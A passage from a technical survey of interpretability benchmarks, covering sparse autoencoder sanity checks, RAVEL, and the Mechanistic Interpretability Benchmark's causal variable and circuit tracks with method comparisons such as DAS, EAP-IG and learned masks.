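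These thresholds cover only the noise in the evaluation. Differences between SAEs trained from the same design matter more. Chanin trained four closely related versions of the Matryoshka SAE three times each and measured them repeatedly during training. Differences between versions accounted for 25% of the variation in Disentangle, differences between training runs of the same version for 26%, and fluctuations during training for the rest. The best version was not the same in all three sets of runs. For Cause, differences between versions accounted for only 2% of the variation, and a different version scored best in each set.

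Small differences between SAEs in earlier rankings are therefore poor evidence that one design is better, unless they persist across several training runs. The scores of 0.657 and 0.641 for different amounts of data show that more data brought no large gain, but the difference is too small to show that it did harm. DAS's lead is much more reliable, since a gap of about 0.16 is far larger than any of this noise. The evidence for the Matryoshka SAE's first place is stronger than for these small differences but weaker than for DAS's lead. The Matryoshka SAE stayed first over a range of sparsity levels, which is better evidence than a single score, and Chanin found that Disentangle could usually distinguish designs as different as Matryoshka and BatchTopK.

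A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin tested for this with artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, which made it possible to check whether SAEs with better scores had recovered more of the true features. RAVEL could not be included because it needs a language model that answers questions about entities such as Paris, and the artificial activations don't come from such a model. Their features also don't represent attributes such as country or language. It is therefore unknown whether SAEs with higher RAVEL scores have more accurate features.

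RAVEL did pass an easier test, which was to distinguish a working SAE from a broken one. When Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each feature had another feature's decoder direction, the Disentangle score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Sparse probing, which tries to predict a concept from a handful of SAE features, gave 0.858 before the shuffle and 0.857 after it, because it never uses the decoder. An SAE with random weights also scored 0.29 on RAVEL. Both of these RAVEL scores are far below the roughly 0.5 that a method gets by changing nothing, presumably because the reconstructions were too poor for the model to answer.

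### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set a higher one. They made part of the SAE random and trained the rest around it, reasoning that a metric which rewards meaningful features should clearly prefer a fully trained SAE. They built three kinds:

- A **frozen decoder** keeps the random directions it started with, so the SAE can learn only when to use each one.
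- A **frozen encoder** keeps its random weights, which largely determine the inputs that activate each feature.
- A **soft-frozen decoder** can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

Their main figures compare the best of these baselines with fully trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained SAEs. In that test, a language model describes a feature and then predicts which texts activate it. The baselines scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The causal editing test is SAEBench's version of RAVEL, which uses a trained mask.

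The 0.69 on probing came from the frozen decoder, and the 0.73 on RAVEL came from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored only 0.66 on probing. The table gives the full RAVEL results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which separate the baselines more clearly. For the fully frozen parts, it shows the better result from two ways of drawing the random weights.

| SAE | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.72 |
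| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.56 | 0.59 |

An SAE whose decoder is frozen at random directions does much worse than a trained one. An empty swap should score 0.5, and the frozen decoder's gain over that baseline is between a quarter and two fifths of the trained SAE's. Only the soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE, and its directions are not entirely random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 with the starting direction allows a direction of length one to have a learned component of length 0.6 perpendicular to it.

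Korznikov and colleagues calculate that, even with this freedom, the chance of any of the 73,728 features lining up with a given concept is practically zero. This is a strong argument about individual features, but the mask can swap many at once. Suppose that 100 features each have a learned component of 0.6 along the direction for "country" and a random component of 0.8. The learned components add up to a length of 60, while the random ones mostly cancel, leaving a length of about 8. A group of features can therefore represent a concept that no single feature does. Tightening the constraint to 0.95, which leaves a learned component of about 0.31, lowered the RAVEL score only to 0.68.

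Korznikov and colleagues also report that the baselines are competitive at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B. The RAVEL scores are weak evidence for this, because every SAE in these two settings, trained or not, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. The models may already have moved the facts away from the entity's name by those layers, which is how Chaudhary and Geiger explain the decline of DAS after layer 7 of GPT-2 small.

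Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. A high RAVEL score in the earlier rankings shows that a mask over the dictionary's features can produce a selective intervention, but not that the dictionary contains a feature for "country". *SAEBench* can still rank SAEs by how well they support such interventions. Interpreting single features requires other evidence, which DAS does not provide either, because it also learns a subspace rather than a set of individually meaningful features.

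## MIB's causal variable track: finding where a model stores a step of its reasoning

RAVEL covers facts that a model has memorized, such as a city's country. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark adds quantities that a model would have to work out while answering, such as the carried digit in a sum. To do well, a method has to find where the model stores that intermediate result, and swapping the stored value has to change the final answer as arithmetic or logic requires.

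### Tasks, models and the private test set

Mueller and colleagues divided MIB into two tracks. The circuit track compares methods for finding the parts of a model that perform a task. The causal variable track compares featurizers by how well they isolate the variables of a hypothesised algorithm. Both tracks use the same four tasks, and the causal variable track adds three attributes from RAVEL. The dataset sizes below come from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition that used MIB.

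| Task | Example or content | Causal variables | Training examples | Examples per test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | The repeated name, and its position | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Arithmetic (addition) | Sums of numbers with up to two digits | The carried digit | 34,400 | 1,000 |
| Multiple choice | The color of an object, which the prompt states | Position of the right answer, and its letter | 110 | 50 |
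| ARC | School science questions with four choices | The same two | 2,251 easy, 1,119 hard | 1,188 easy, 586 hard |
| RAVEL | Questions about cities | Country, continent, language | 100,000 | 1,000 |

The models are Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues used a model for a task only if it answered at least 75% of the questions correctly, because a model that cannot add, for example, has no working addition algorithm to find.

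Mueller and colleagues fix the counterfactual inputs in advance and also keep a private test set. To get a score on it, researchers upload a featurizer, its inverse and a list of the features they assign to the variable. They may also supply code that picks the token position for each prompt. The leaderboard, hosted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, then runs the swaps on the private questions. For indirect object identification, these contain names and objects that do not appear in the public training and test data.

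### The carried digit in 17 + 25

The hypothesised algorithm for addition is the one children learn at school. If the model uses it, replacing only the carry in the base, 17 + 25, with the carry from the source, 30 + 47, should change the answer from 42 to 32.

This pair is useful because it separates the carry from the other things that an activation might hold. Each possibility leads to a different answer:

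| What the swapped features hold | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 42 |
| The carry | 32 |
| The last digit of the answer | 47 |
| The sum of the units (7 instead of 12) | 37 |
| The whole answer | 77 |

A source is less informative when it has the same carry as the original sum. With 38 + 47, which also carries 1, the answer should stay at 42 whether or not the carry is swapped. Two random digits add up to 10 or more in 45% of cases, so two random sums have the same carry about half the time (0.45² + 0.55² ≈ 0.5). A method that changed nothing would therefore score about 50% on a test made only of random pairs, but it would fail on pairs chosen so that the carries always differ.

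### Algorithms for the other tasks

In the multiple-choice task, a prompt might state that a box is brown, ask for its color and offer A. gray, B. black, C. white and D. brown. The hypothesised algorithm first finds the position of the right answer (fourth), then looks up the letter at that position (D). Mueller and colleagues want to locate these two variables separately, but in ordinary questions the variables always change together. If a second prompt, the source, has the same letters but lists brown second, its position is second and its letter is B. Copying either variable's value from the source into the original prompt's run should make the model answer B, so this pair of prompts cannot distinguish the two variables.

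The remedy is to change the letters as well. In this table, the new letters are Q, R, S and T:

| Source | Answer if the position is swapped | Answer if the letter is swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Same letters, brown second | B | B |
| New letters, brown fourth | D | T |
| New letters, brown second | B | R |

In the last row, the source's answer is R and the base's is D, so B is the answer to neither question. A model that answers B must have taken "second place" from the source and looked up the letter in the base's list, much as an answer of 32 must combine one sum's digits with the other's carry.

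For cities, the algorithm looks up the country, continent and language, and the question determines which one it returns. As in the original RAVEL, the test includes questions about both the swapped attribute and the others.

Indirect object identification needs a slightly different test. To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a model can find the name that occurs twice and choose the other one. Earlier research on GPT-2 small found that the model marks the repeated name in two ways, by the name itself (John) and by its position (second). A simple algorithm adds the two signals:

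preference for Mary over John = a × name signal + b × position signal

Each signal is +1 if it points to John as the repeated name and −1 if it points to Mary. The preference is normally a + b. Reversing only the position signal changes it to a − b, which may still favor Mary. The predicted answer might therefore stay the same even when the swap has worked, so MIB scores this task on the difference between the two names' logits instead of on accuracy.

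The choice of pairs matters here too. If the source starts "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", only the position changes, so features that carried both the name and the position would pass this test as easily as features that carried only the position. A source that ends in "John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave" distinguishes the two, because the name changes while its position stays second.

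### Results for cities

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with masks over neurons, principal components and SAE features. Their baseline replaces the full vector without using a featurizer. The scores below are interchange intervention accuracies in percent. The first number is the average over layers, and the number in brackets is the score at the method's best layer.

| Method | Gemma-2: continent | Country | Language | Llama-3.1: continent | Country | Language |
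|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Mask on neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| Mask on principal components | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| Mask on SAE features | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Full vector | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

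DAS scores highest in every column on both measures. At the best layer, its lead over neurons shrinks to two points for country in Gemma-2 and three for continent in Llama-3.1, but grows from nine to 14 points for continent in Gemma-2.

Neurons average higher than SAE features in all six columns, by one to four points. At the best layer, SAE features lead by one point each for Gemma-2's continent and language. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons as a unit of analysis, except for Gemma-2's continent, though the one-point lead there is small. Llama-3.1's best layers are stronger evidence for their conclusion, since neurons lead there by eight points for continent and seven for language.

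Most of these scores are not far from what a method could get without finding anything. Muratore and Mathis's random subspaces score about 50% for country and 61% for continent. The SAE averages are no better for country (49% and 50%) and only slightly better for continent (64%). Even DAS averages 57% or 58% for country.

### Results for multiple choice

| Method | Gemma-2: position | Letter | Llama-3.1: position | Letter |
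|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 95 (97) | 77 (91) | 94 (100) |
| Mask on neurons | 63 (84) | 84 (99) | 66 (73) | 86 (100) |
| Mask on principal components | 52 (81) | 57 (96) | 53 (74) | 65 (99) |
| Mask on SAE features | 51 (65) | 73 (90) | 58 (65) | 80 (99) |
| Full vector | 44 (77) | 61 (100) | 46 (68) | 77 (100) |

For the letter, the order on Gemma-2 flips at the best layer, where replacing the full vector scores 100%, neurons 99% and DAS 97%. Shortly before the model answers, the final activation holds the letter the model is about to write and little else that matters, so swapping the whole vector works, and a high score at such a layer doesn't show that a featurizer can isolate the letter.

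The position is a better test. The full vector reaches only 77% on Gemma-2 and 68% on Llama-3.1 at its best layer, while DAS reaches 93% and 91%. The activation must therefore contain other information that spoils the answer when it is swapped along with the position, and DAS leaves most of that information in place. SAE features reach only 65% on both models, worse than the full vector, even though a mask can include every feature. This could be because part of the position lies in the reconstruction error, which MIB does not swap, or because the mask was badly trained.

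On Qwen-2.5, nearly every method finds the position perfectly at some layer, and the full vector scores 99%. DAS still has a much higher average than the full vector (78% against 49%). Mueller and colleagues did not run SAEs on Qwen-2.5 or on indirect object identification, so their conclusion about SAEs is based on the other tasks, on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1.

Both ways of summarizing the layers have drawbacks. The average penalizes a method for failing at layers where the variable may not exist yet, even though no hypothesis requires the model to store the answer's position at every layer. Reporting the best layer comes closer to showing where the variable is, but picking the highest of many scores favors methods whose results vary a lot. The multiple-choice test set also has only 50 questions, so differences of two or three points mean little.

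### A second run on Gemma-2

Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, repeated the multiple-choice comparison on Gemma-2 with five random seeds. They intervened only at the final token and chose each method's layer on separate data before testing it. They also added their own method, PLOT, which first records how the algorithm's answers change when each causal variable is swapped, and how the model's output probabilities change when each candidate part of the network is swapped. It then pairs variables with parts that have similar effects, using optimal transport, a technique for matching two collections with the least total mismatch. This matching requires no training by gradient descent. The search can start with whole layers and then move to principal components within the selected layers.

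The accuracies below are averages over the five seeds, in percent. The layers are those selected in the first run, out of Gemma-2's 26.

| Method | Position | Letter | Average | Minutes | Layer for position | Layer for letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, every layer | 92.2 | 87.0 | 89.6 | 510 | 17 | 20 |
| DAS, layers chosen by PLOT | 88.1 | 86.9 | 87.5 | 25 | 17 | 24 |
| PLOT, principal components | 76.4 | 95.8 | 86.1 | 68 | 17 | 24 |
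| Mask on principal components | 77.0 | 94.4 | 85.7 | 15 | 17 | 23 |
| Mask on SAE features | 71.3 | 79.9 | 75.6 | 15 | 20 | 23 |
| Mask on neurons | 78.8 | 66.1 | 72.5 | 14 | 17 | 23 |

All but one of the methods locate the position at layer 17, and all locate the letter at layer 20 or later. The hypothesised algorithm also computes the position before the letter, so the layers are useful evidence in addition to the accuracies.

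DAS again has the highest average, but the ranking below it differs from MIB's. The mask on principal components comes close to DAS and beats it on the letter. SAE features do better than neurons overall, because neurons score only 66.1% on the letter, compared with 99% at their best layer in MIB. The two experiments differ in token positions and in the method for choosing layers, and either difference could be responsible. The claim that SAE features are no better than neurons therefore depends on the setup, even with the same task and model, while DAS's lead over both is more robust.

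Achieving that lead meant training DAS at every layer and with several subspace sizes, which took eight and a half hours, while each mask took about 15 minutes. Using PLOT to choose the layers first cut the time by 95% but lowered accuracy by about two points.

### Regions instead of directions

SAEs describe every activation with the same dictionary of directions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, tried another unsupervised method on MIB, a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA). It divides the space of activations into regions and gives each one a center and a few directions of its own. An activation in region *k* is then approximately

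h ≈ μₖ + Wₖzₖ

where μₖ is the center of the region, the columns of Wₖ are its directions, and zₖ holds the activation's coordinates along them. An activation can also belong partly to several regions. As with the SAEs, a mask trained on counterfactual labels chooses which of these features to swap. Shafran and colleagues took the scores of the other methods from Mueller and colleagues. They correspond to the best-layer results above, with small differences.

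| Model and variable | SAE | MFA | Mask on neurons | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2, country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2, language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2, position of the answer | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1, country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1, language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
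| Llama-3.1, position of the answer | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beats the SAEs in every row, by 4 to 15 points. It outscores DAS on continent, but its leads of 1.5 and 0.5 points are too small to show that it is better, especially because Shafran and colleagues tested MFA on the validation data and did not rerun DAS. On the position of the answer, DAS leads by 12 points on Gemma-2 and 21 on Llama-3.1.

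The comparison with SAEs isn't quite fair either, because Shafran and colleagues trained these MFAs on MIB's own training prompts, whereas public SAEs are trained on general text and have to cover every topic in it. Still, MFA learned its features without country or continent labels, so a method doesn't need labels to learn features that do a good deal better than those of current SAEs on this benchmark.

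Shafran and colleagues also restricted the mask to the regions of Gemma-2's MFA, leaving out the directions inside them. The scores for cities hardly changed (86% for continent, 59% for country and 64% for language), but the score for the position of the answer fell from 80% to 39%. Cities on the same continent apparently lie in the same regions, whereas the position of an answer is a smaller variation within a region.

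### The missing carry

No method did well on the carried digit. These are the averages over layers, again with the best layer in brackets:

| Method | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Mask on neurons | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Mask on principal components | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| Mask on SAE features | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Full vector | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |

On Gemma-2, every method's average score is within four points of the score from replacing the full vector, which cannot isolate a carry. At the best layer, the three masks reach 43% or 44%, and DAS does no better than the full vector. This is the clearest case in MIB of DAS losing its lead. On Llama-3.1, however, DAS scores 19 points more than the full vector on average and 20 more at the best layer. It has therefore found something related to the carry, but a third of the answers are still wrong.

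The models may have no carry variable. A model could solve 17 + 25 by estimating that the answer is around 40 and separately working out that it ends in 2, which gives 42 without representing a carry. Alternatively, the models may represent the carry non-linearly. DAS and the masks on neurons and principal components exchange coordinates along straight directions. If the carry depends on a more complicated combination of coordinates, exchanging a few of them would not transfer it cleanly.

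DAS can find a carry that is stored in linear form. Chang and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to add two four-digit binary numbers. It reads one pair of digits at a time, starting from the right, and keeps a state of 16 numbers between steps. DAS found the three internal carries with an average accuracy of 99.1%, each in the state where the algorithm would put it. But only the state can carry information about earlier digits to later steps, so this network has little alternative to storing the carries there. A transformer can access all the digits at any point in its computation, so it has less need to compute a carry and store it.

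### Non-linear variants of DAS

The BlackboxNLP workshop, a regular meeting on the analysis of language models, used MIB for an open competition in 2025. Only one team, led by Lea Hirlimann, entered the causal variable track. It submitted two extensions of DAS. The more powerful one passes the features *x* through a small neural network during training:

h = GeLU(W_up x), x̂ = tanh(W_down h)

GeLU is a smooth variant of ReLU, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The simpler extension, called orthogonal, leaves out the network and applies only tanh.

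Both gave large improvements for cities on Llama-3.1:

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Orthogonal variant | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Variant with a network | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) |

The gain for country is the most valuable because ordinary DAS came closest to having no effect on that attribute. There was less room for improvement on multiple choice, where the variant with a network raised Llama-3.1's average from 77% to 81% for position and from 94% to 95% for the letter. The team submitted no results for Gemma-2.

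The results don't establish that Llama-3.1 stores facts about cities in a non-linear form. The network's extra power made no difference for cities. Arad and colleagues also state that the network is active only in training. If the final swap uses an ordinary rotation, the team found better linear directions, and the non-linear step only helped training reach them.

Arad and colleagues ask for more controls before anyone treats the new features as the model's own, because a sufficiently flexible featurizer can compute a variable that the model does not contain. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) describes non-linear maps that achieved near-perfect interchange accuracy even on models with random weights.

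The carry offers a small check of this kind. On Llama-3.1, the orthogonal variant averaged 53% and DAS averaged 54%, and both reached 65% at the best layer. A featurizer that could invent any variable should have invented a carry, so the simpler variant is probably not that flexible. Its failure is also weak evidence against a non-linear carry in Llama-3.1, although a single tanh covers few of the forms such a carry could take. The team did not submit the more powerful variant for addition. The leaderboard stayed open after the competition, but the 2026 experiments with PLOT and MFA did not test the carry in MIB's language models.

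## MIB's circuit track: finding the parts of a model that perform a task

In MIB's circuit track, a method only has to find the parts of a model that perform a task, without explaining what they represent. Unlike the causal variable track, this doesn't require a hypothesis about what the model computes.

A circuit is a subset of a model's computation graph that is enough to perform a task. The graph's nodes are the input embedding, the attention heads (units that carry out attention in parallel within a layer) and the MLPs. Its edges carry one node's output to a later node. Every node writes to the residual stream, so an early node has an edge to almost everything after it. A circuit method gives each node or edge a score, and those with the highest scores form the circuit. It doesn't look for a direction that encodes, for example, the repeated name in the sentence where John gives Mary an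 apple, so this track's main results don't compare DAS with SAE features.

### Faithfulness and the size of a circuit

To test a circuit, researchers run the model on the original prompt but give every edge outside the circuit the value it has on a counterfactual prompt with a different answer. The model should still give its original answer, whereas a successful swap in the causal variable track usually changes the answer.

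Let *m* be the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the counterfactual prompt's answer. For a circuit *C* in a full model *N*,

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every edge has its counterfactual value. Suppose the full model prefers "Mary" to "John" by 3, and the empty circuit gives −3. A circuit that gives 0 has a faithfulness of 3/6, or 0.5. One that gives 9 has a faithfulness of 12/6, or 2, so it prefers the right answer more strongly than the model does. This can happen because some components push against the right answer, and a circuit may leave them out.

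Methods differ in what they select, so MIB converts every circuit to a weighted number of edges:

size = sum over the circuit's edges of (neurons included from the sending node / all its neurons)

If an attention head has 100 outgoing edges, including the whole head counts as 100 edges, while including only a quarter of the neurons in its output counts as 25. A method that selects whole nodes therefore reaches the edge limit quickly, especially when it selects early nodes with many outgoing edges.

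### Two scores for the same curve

Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use "faithfulness" for two goals. Some want the subgraph that makes the model do the task well, while others want the smallest subgraph that reproduces the model's behavior, including its mistakes. MIB has a score for each goal. Both scores are calculated from circuits of nine sizes, ranging from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges, plus the full model.

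The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grows, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. Here is an invented example with fewer sizes:

| Method | Empty | 10% of edges | 20% | 50% | Full model | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
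| B | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.39 | 0.49 |

Each area is the sum of its strips, and a strip's area is its average height times its width. A's CPR is therefore 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.93. B scores better on CPR because its circuits exaggerate the model's preference, while A scores better on CMD because its circuits stay close to the model.

MIB ranks edges by how much they help the right answer for CPR, and by the size of their effect in either direction for CMD. The CMD ranking ignores direction because a circuit that reproduces the model's behavior must also include the parts that work against the right answer.

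Adding edges in random order provides a baseline. Faithfulness stays near 0 until the circuit contains half of the edges, then rises to 1 as the rest are added. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Matryoshka attribution* that this gives a CPR of about 0.25, which corresponds to a CMD of 0.75.

### Five ways to score edges

The direct way is to apply activation patching to one edge at a time and record how far *m* falls. This measures each edge's individual effect exactly but requires a forward pass for every edge on every prompt.

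Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a linear approximation. When researchers apply it to edges, they call it edge attribution patching (EAP):

estimated effect = (original value − counterfactual value) · gradient of m

The gradient describes how *m* changes when the edge's value changes slightly. One backward pass computes this gradient for every edge, so the number of passes needed no longer grows with the number of edges.

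The approximation fails when the effect of a large change is not proportional to that of a small one. Suppose an edge's value *a* contributes min(*a*, 1) to *m*, and *a* is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching the edge lowers *m* by 1. But the contribution is capped at 1, so the gradient at *a* = 3 is 0 and attribution patching estimates no effect.

The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. With points at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, only the first has a gradient of 1, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. With more points, the estimate approaches the true value of 1. One form of EAP-IG blends the prompts' input embeddings and runs the model on the result, while the other blends the activations inside the model.

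Learned edge masks work like the learned binary mask, but each gate controls an edge instead of a feature. Here an open gate keeps the edge's original value, and training minimizes the number of open gates while preserving the model's answer.

The information flow routes method works backwards from the output and estimates how much each incoming vector contributes to the sum at a node. It needs neither a counterfactual prompt nor a gradient, but a large contribution may have nothing to do with the task. Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and learned masks did better than the alternatives.

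### CMD results, and the advantage of matching the test

Arad and colleagues report the following CMD scores on the private test set. Lower scores are better. "Mean" marks a version of EAP that replaces an edge's value with its average over many prompts. The other three attribution columns use counterfactual values.

| Task and model | Random | EAP, mean | EAP | EAP-IG, inputs | EAP-IG, activations |
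|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Indirect object, Gemma-2 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
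| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| ARC easy, Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ARC easy, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| ARC challenge, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

All the attribution methods are far better than chance. Integrated gradients help most on indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5, where they cut the distance from 0.15 to 0.02 or less. But on science questions in Llama-3.1, the activation version did much worse than plain EAP. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) later tested RelP, a different way of computing the gradient, on Llama-3.1. RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second-best on the other two.

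Counterfactual values beat averages in every row, but the test favors them because it also fills the rest of the model with counterfactual values. Both prompts about Mary and John describe two people in a store. An edge that carries only this shared information has the same value on both prompts, so a circuit can leave it out without loss. Averaging over many prompts can erase the shared information, and EAP with averages may then give a high score to an edge whose value the test already supplies. The choice of replacement also matters outside MIB. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports that changing it can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

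### A model whose circuit is known

Faithfulness is an indirect test, since nobody knows the true circuit of GPT-2 or Llama-3.1. MIB therefore includes a model from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers trained to perform tasks through circuits chosen in advance. On this model, a method's score is the probability that it ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge from outside it, so guessing should give about 0.5.

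| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 |
| EAP, mean | 0.78 |
| EAP, optimal constant | 0.77 |
| EAP | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.44 |

The "optimal constant" version replaces an edge's value with the fixed value that does the least damage. Here the averages do better than counterfactual values for plain EAP, the reverse of the CMD results. The input version of EAP-IG, which has some of the best CMD scores, comes last among the attribution methods. These results come from one artificial model and the gaps are modest, so they aren't enough reason to prefer averages. But they support the suspicion that some of the advantage of counterfactual values under CMD comes from the match between method and test.

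### Why exact measurement does not always win

Direct patching does not always give better circuits than attribution patching, which only approximates it. On GPT-2's indirect object task, direct patching scores higher than the input version of EAP-IG, with a CPR of 2.30 against 1.85. On Qwen-2.5, it scores lower on both indirect object identification (1.21 against 1.63) and multiple choice (0.85 against 1.16).

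The measurement is exact, but it measures each edge alone in an otherwise intact model. The benchmark then keeps a small group of edges and replaces all the others, and an edge may have a different effect in those surroundings. In GPT-2, for example, attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. If a researcher disables them, backup heads take over, so the output changes less than it otherwise would. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured an effect of only 0.14 for the primary name movers and 0.74 for their backups. When they held some of the later components at their original values, so that these could not compensate, the effect of the primaries rose to 1.16 and that of the backups fell to 0.60.

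EAP-IG also estimates effects one edge at a time, but it computes some of its gradients at states between the two prompts, where many components have moved towards their counterfactual values. These states are closer to the test conditions than the intact model is, which may be why EAP-IG sometimes does better than measuring each edge's effect directly.

Exact measurement is still useful despite interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared exact patching with JuntaLearner, their own method, which learns a ranking by patching whole sets of attention heads together. Across 15 combinations of model and task, both methods had an average faithfulness of 0.59, on a scale that gives small circuits more weight. Exact patching reached this score only when heads that help the answer were ranked first. Ranking heads by the size of their effect, whether helpful or harmful, lowered its score to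 0.50.

### Combining methods and dropping unstable edges

Three teams entered the circuit track of the 2025 BlackboxNLP competition. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods. Their parallel ensemble averages the edge scores from EAP and both forms of EAP-IG. Their sequential ensemble starts a learned mask from EAP-IG's scores, and their hybrid ensemble averages all four sets of scores.

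In a paper with the same main title, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how they used them to choose edges. When they computed the scores on ten samples of the data, 9.1% of GPT-2's edges for indirect object identification were helpful in some samples and harmful in others. They resampled the data to find such edges and dropped them. They also reserved a minimum share of each circuit for helpful edges. Finally, where MIB builds a circuit step by step, they used integer programming to search for the connected set of edges with the highest total score.

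The private-test results for the three combinations that both teams attempted are below. IO stands for indirect object identification and MC for multiple choice.

| Method | CMD: GPT-2 IO | Qwen IO | Qwen MC | CPR: GPT-2 IO | Qwen IO | Qwen MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 |
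| Parallel ensemble | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Sequential ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Better edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |

The hybrid ensemble had the highest CPR, or tied for it, in all three cases. Better edge selection had the lowest CMD on both indirect object tasks, though CMD was already so low there that little room for improvement remained. On multiple choice with Llama-3.1, it did much worse than the input version of EAP-IG, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.14. The third team's method, which scores whole paths from input to output, did well on GPT-2 (a CPR of 2.24) and poorly on Qwen-2.5 (0.35). Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method seems to depend on which score is used. They did not compare running times,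 and the teams left many combinations of model and task untested.

Nikankin and colleagues' validation results depend heavily on the choice of metric. Dropping unstable edges alone raised CPR in all six combinations they tried but made CMD worse in four of them. On Qwen-2.5's indirect object task, CMD grew from 0.03 to 0.28. Integer programming brought only modest gains, even though it was much better at maximizing the total edge score. One would expect this if a circuit's effect is not the sum of its edges' separate effects.

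### Learned rankings and the problem of overshoot

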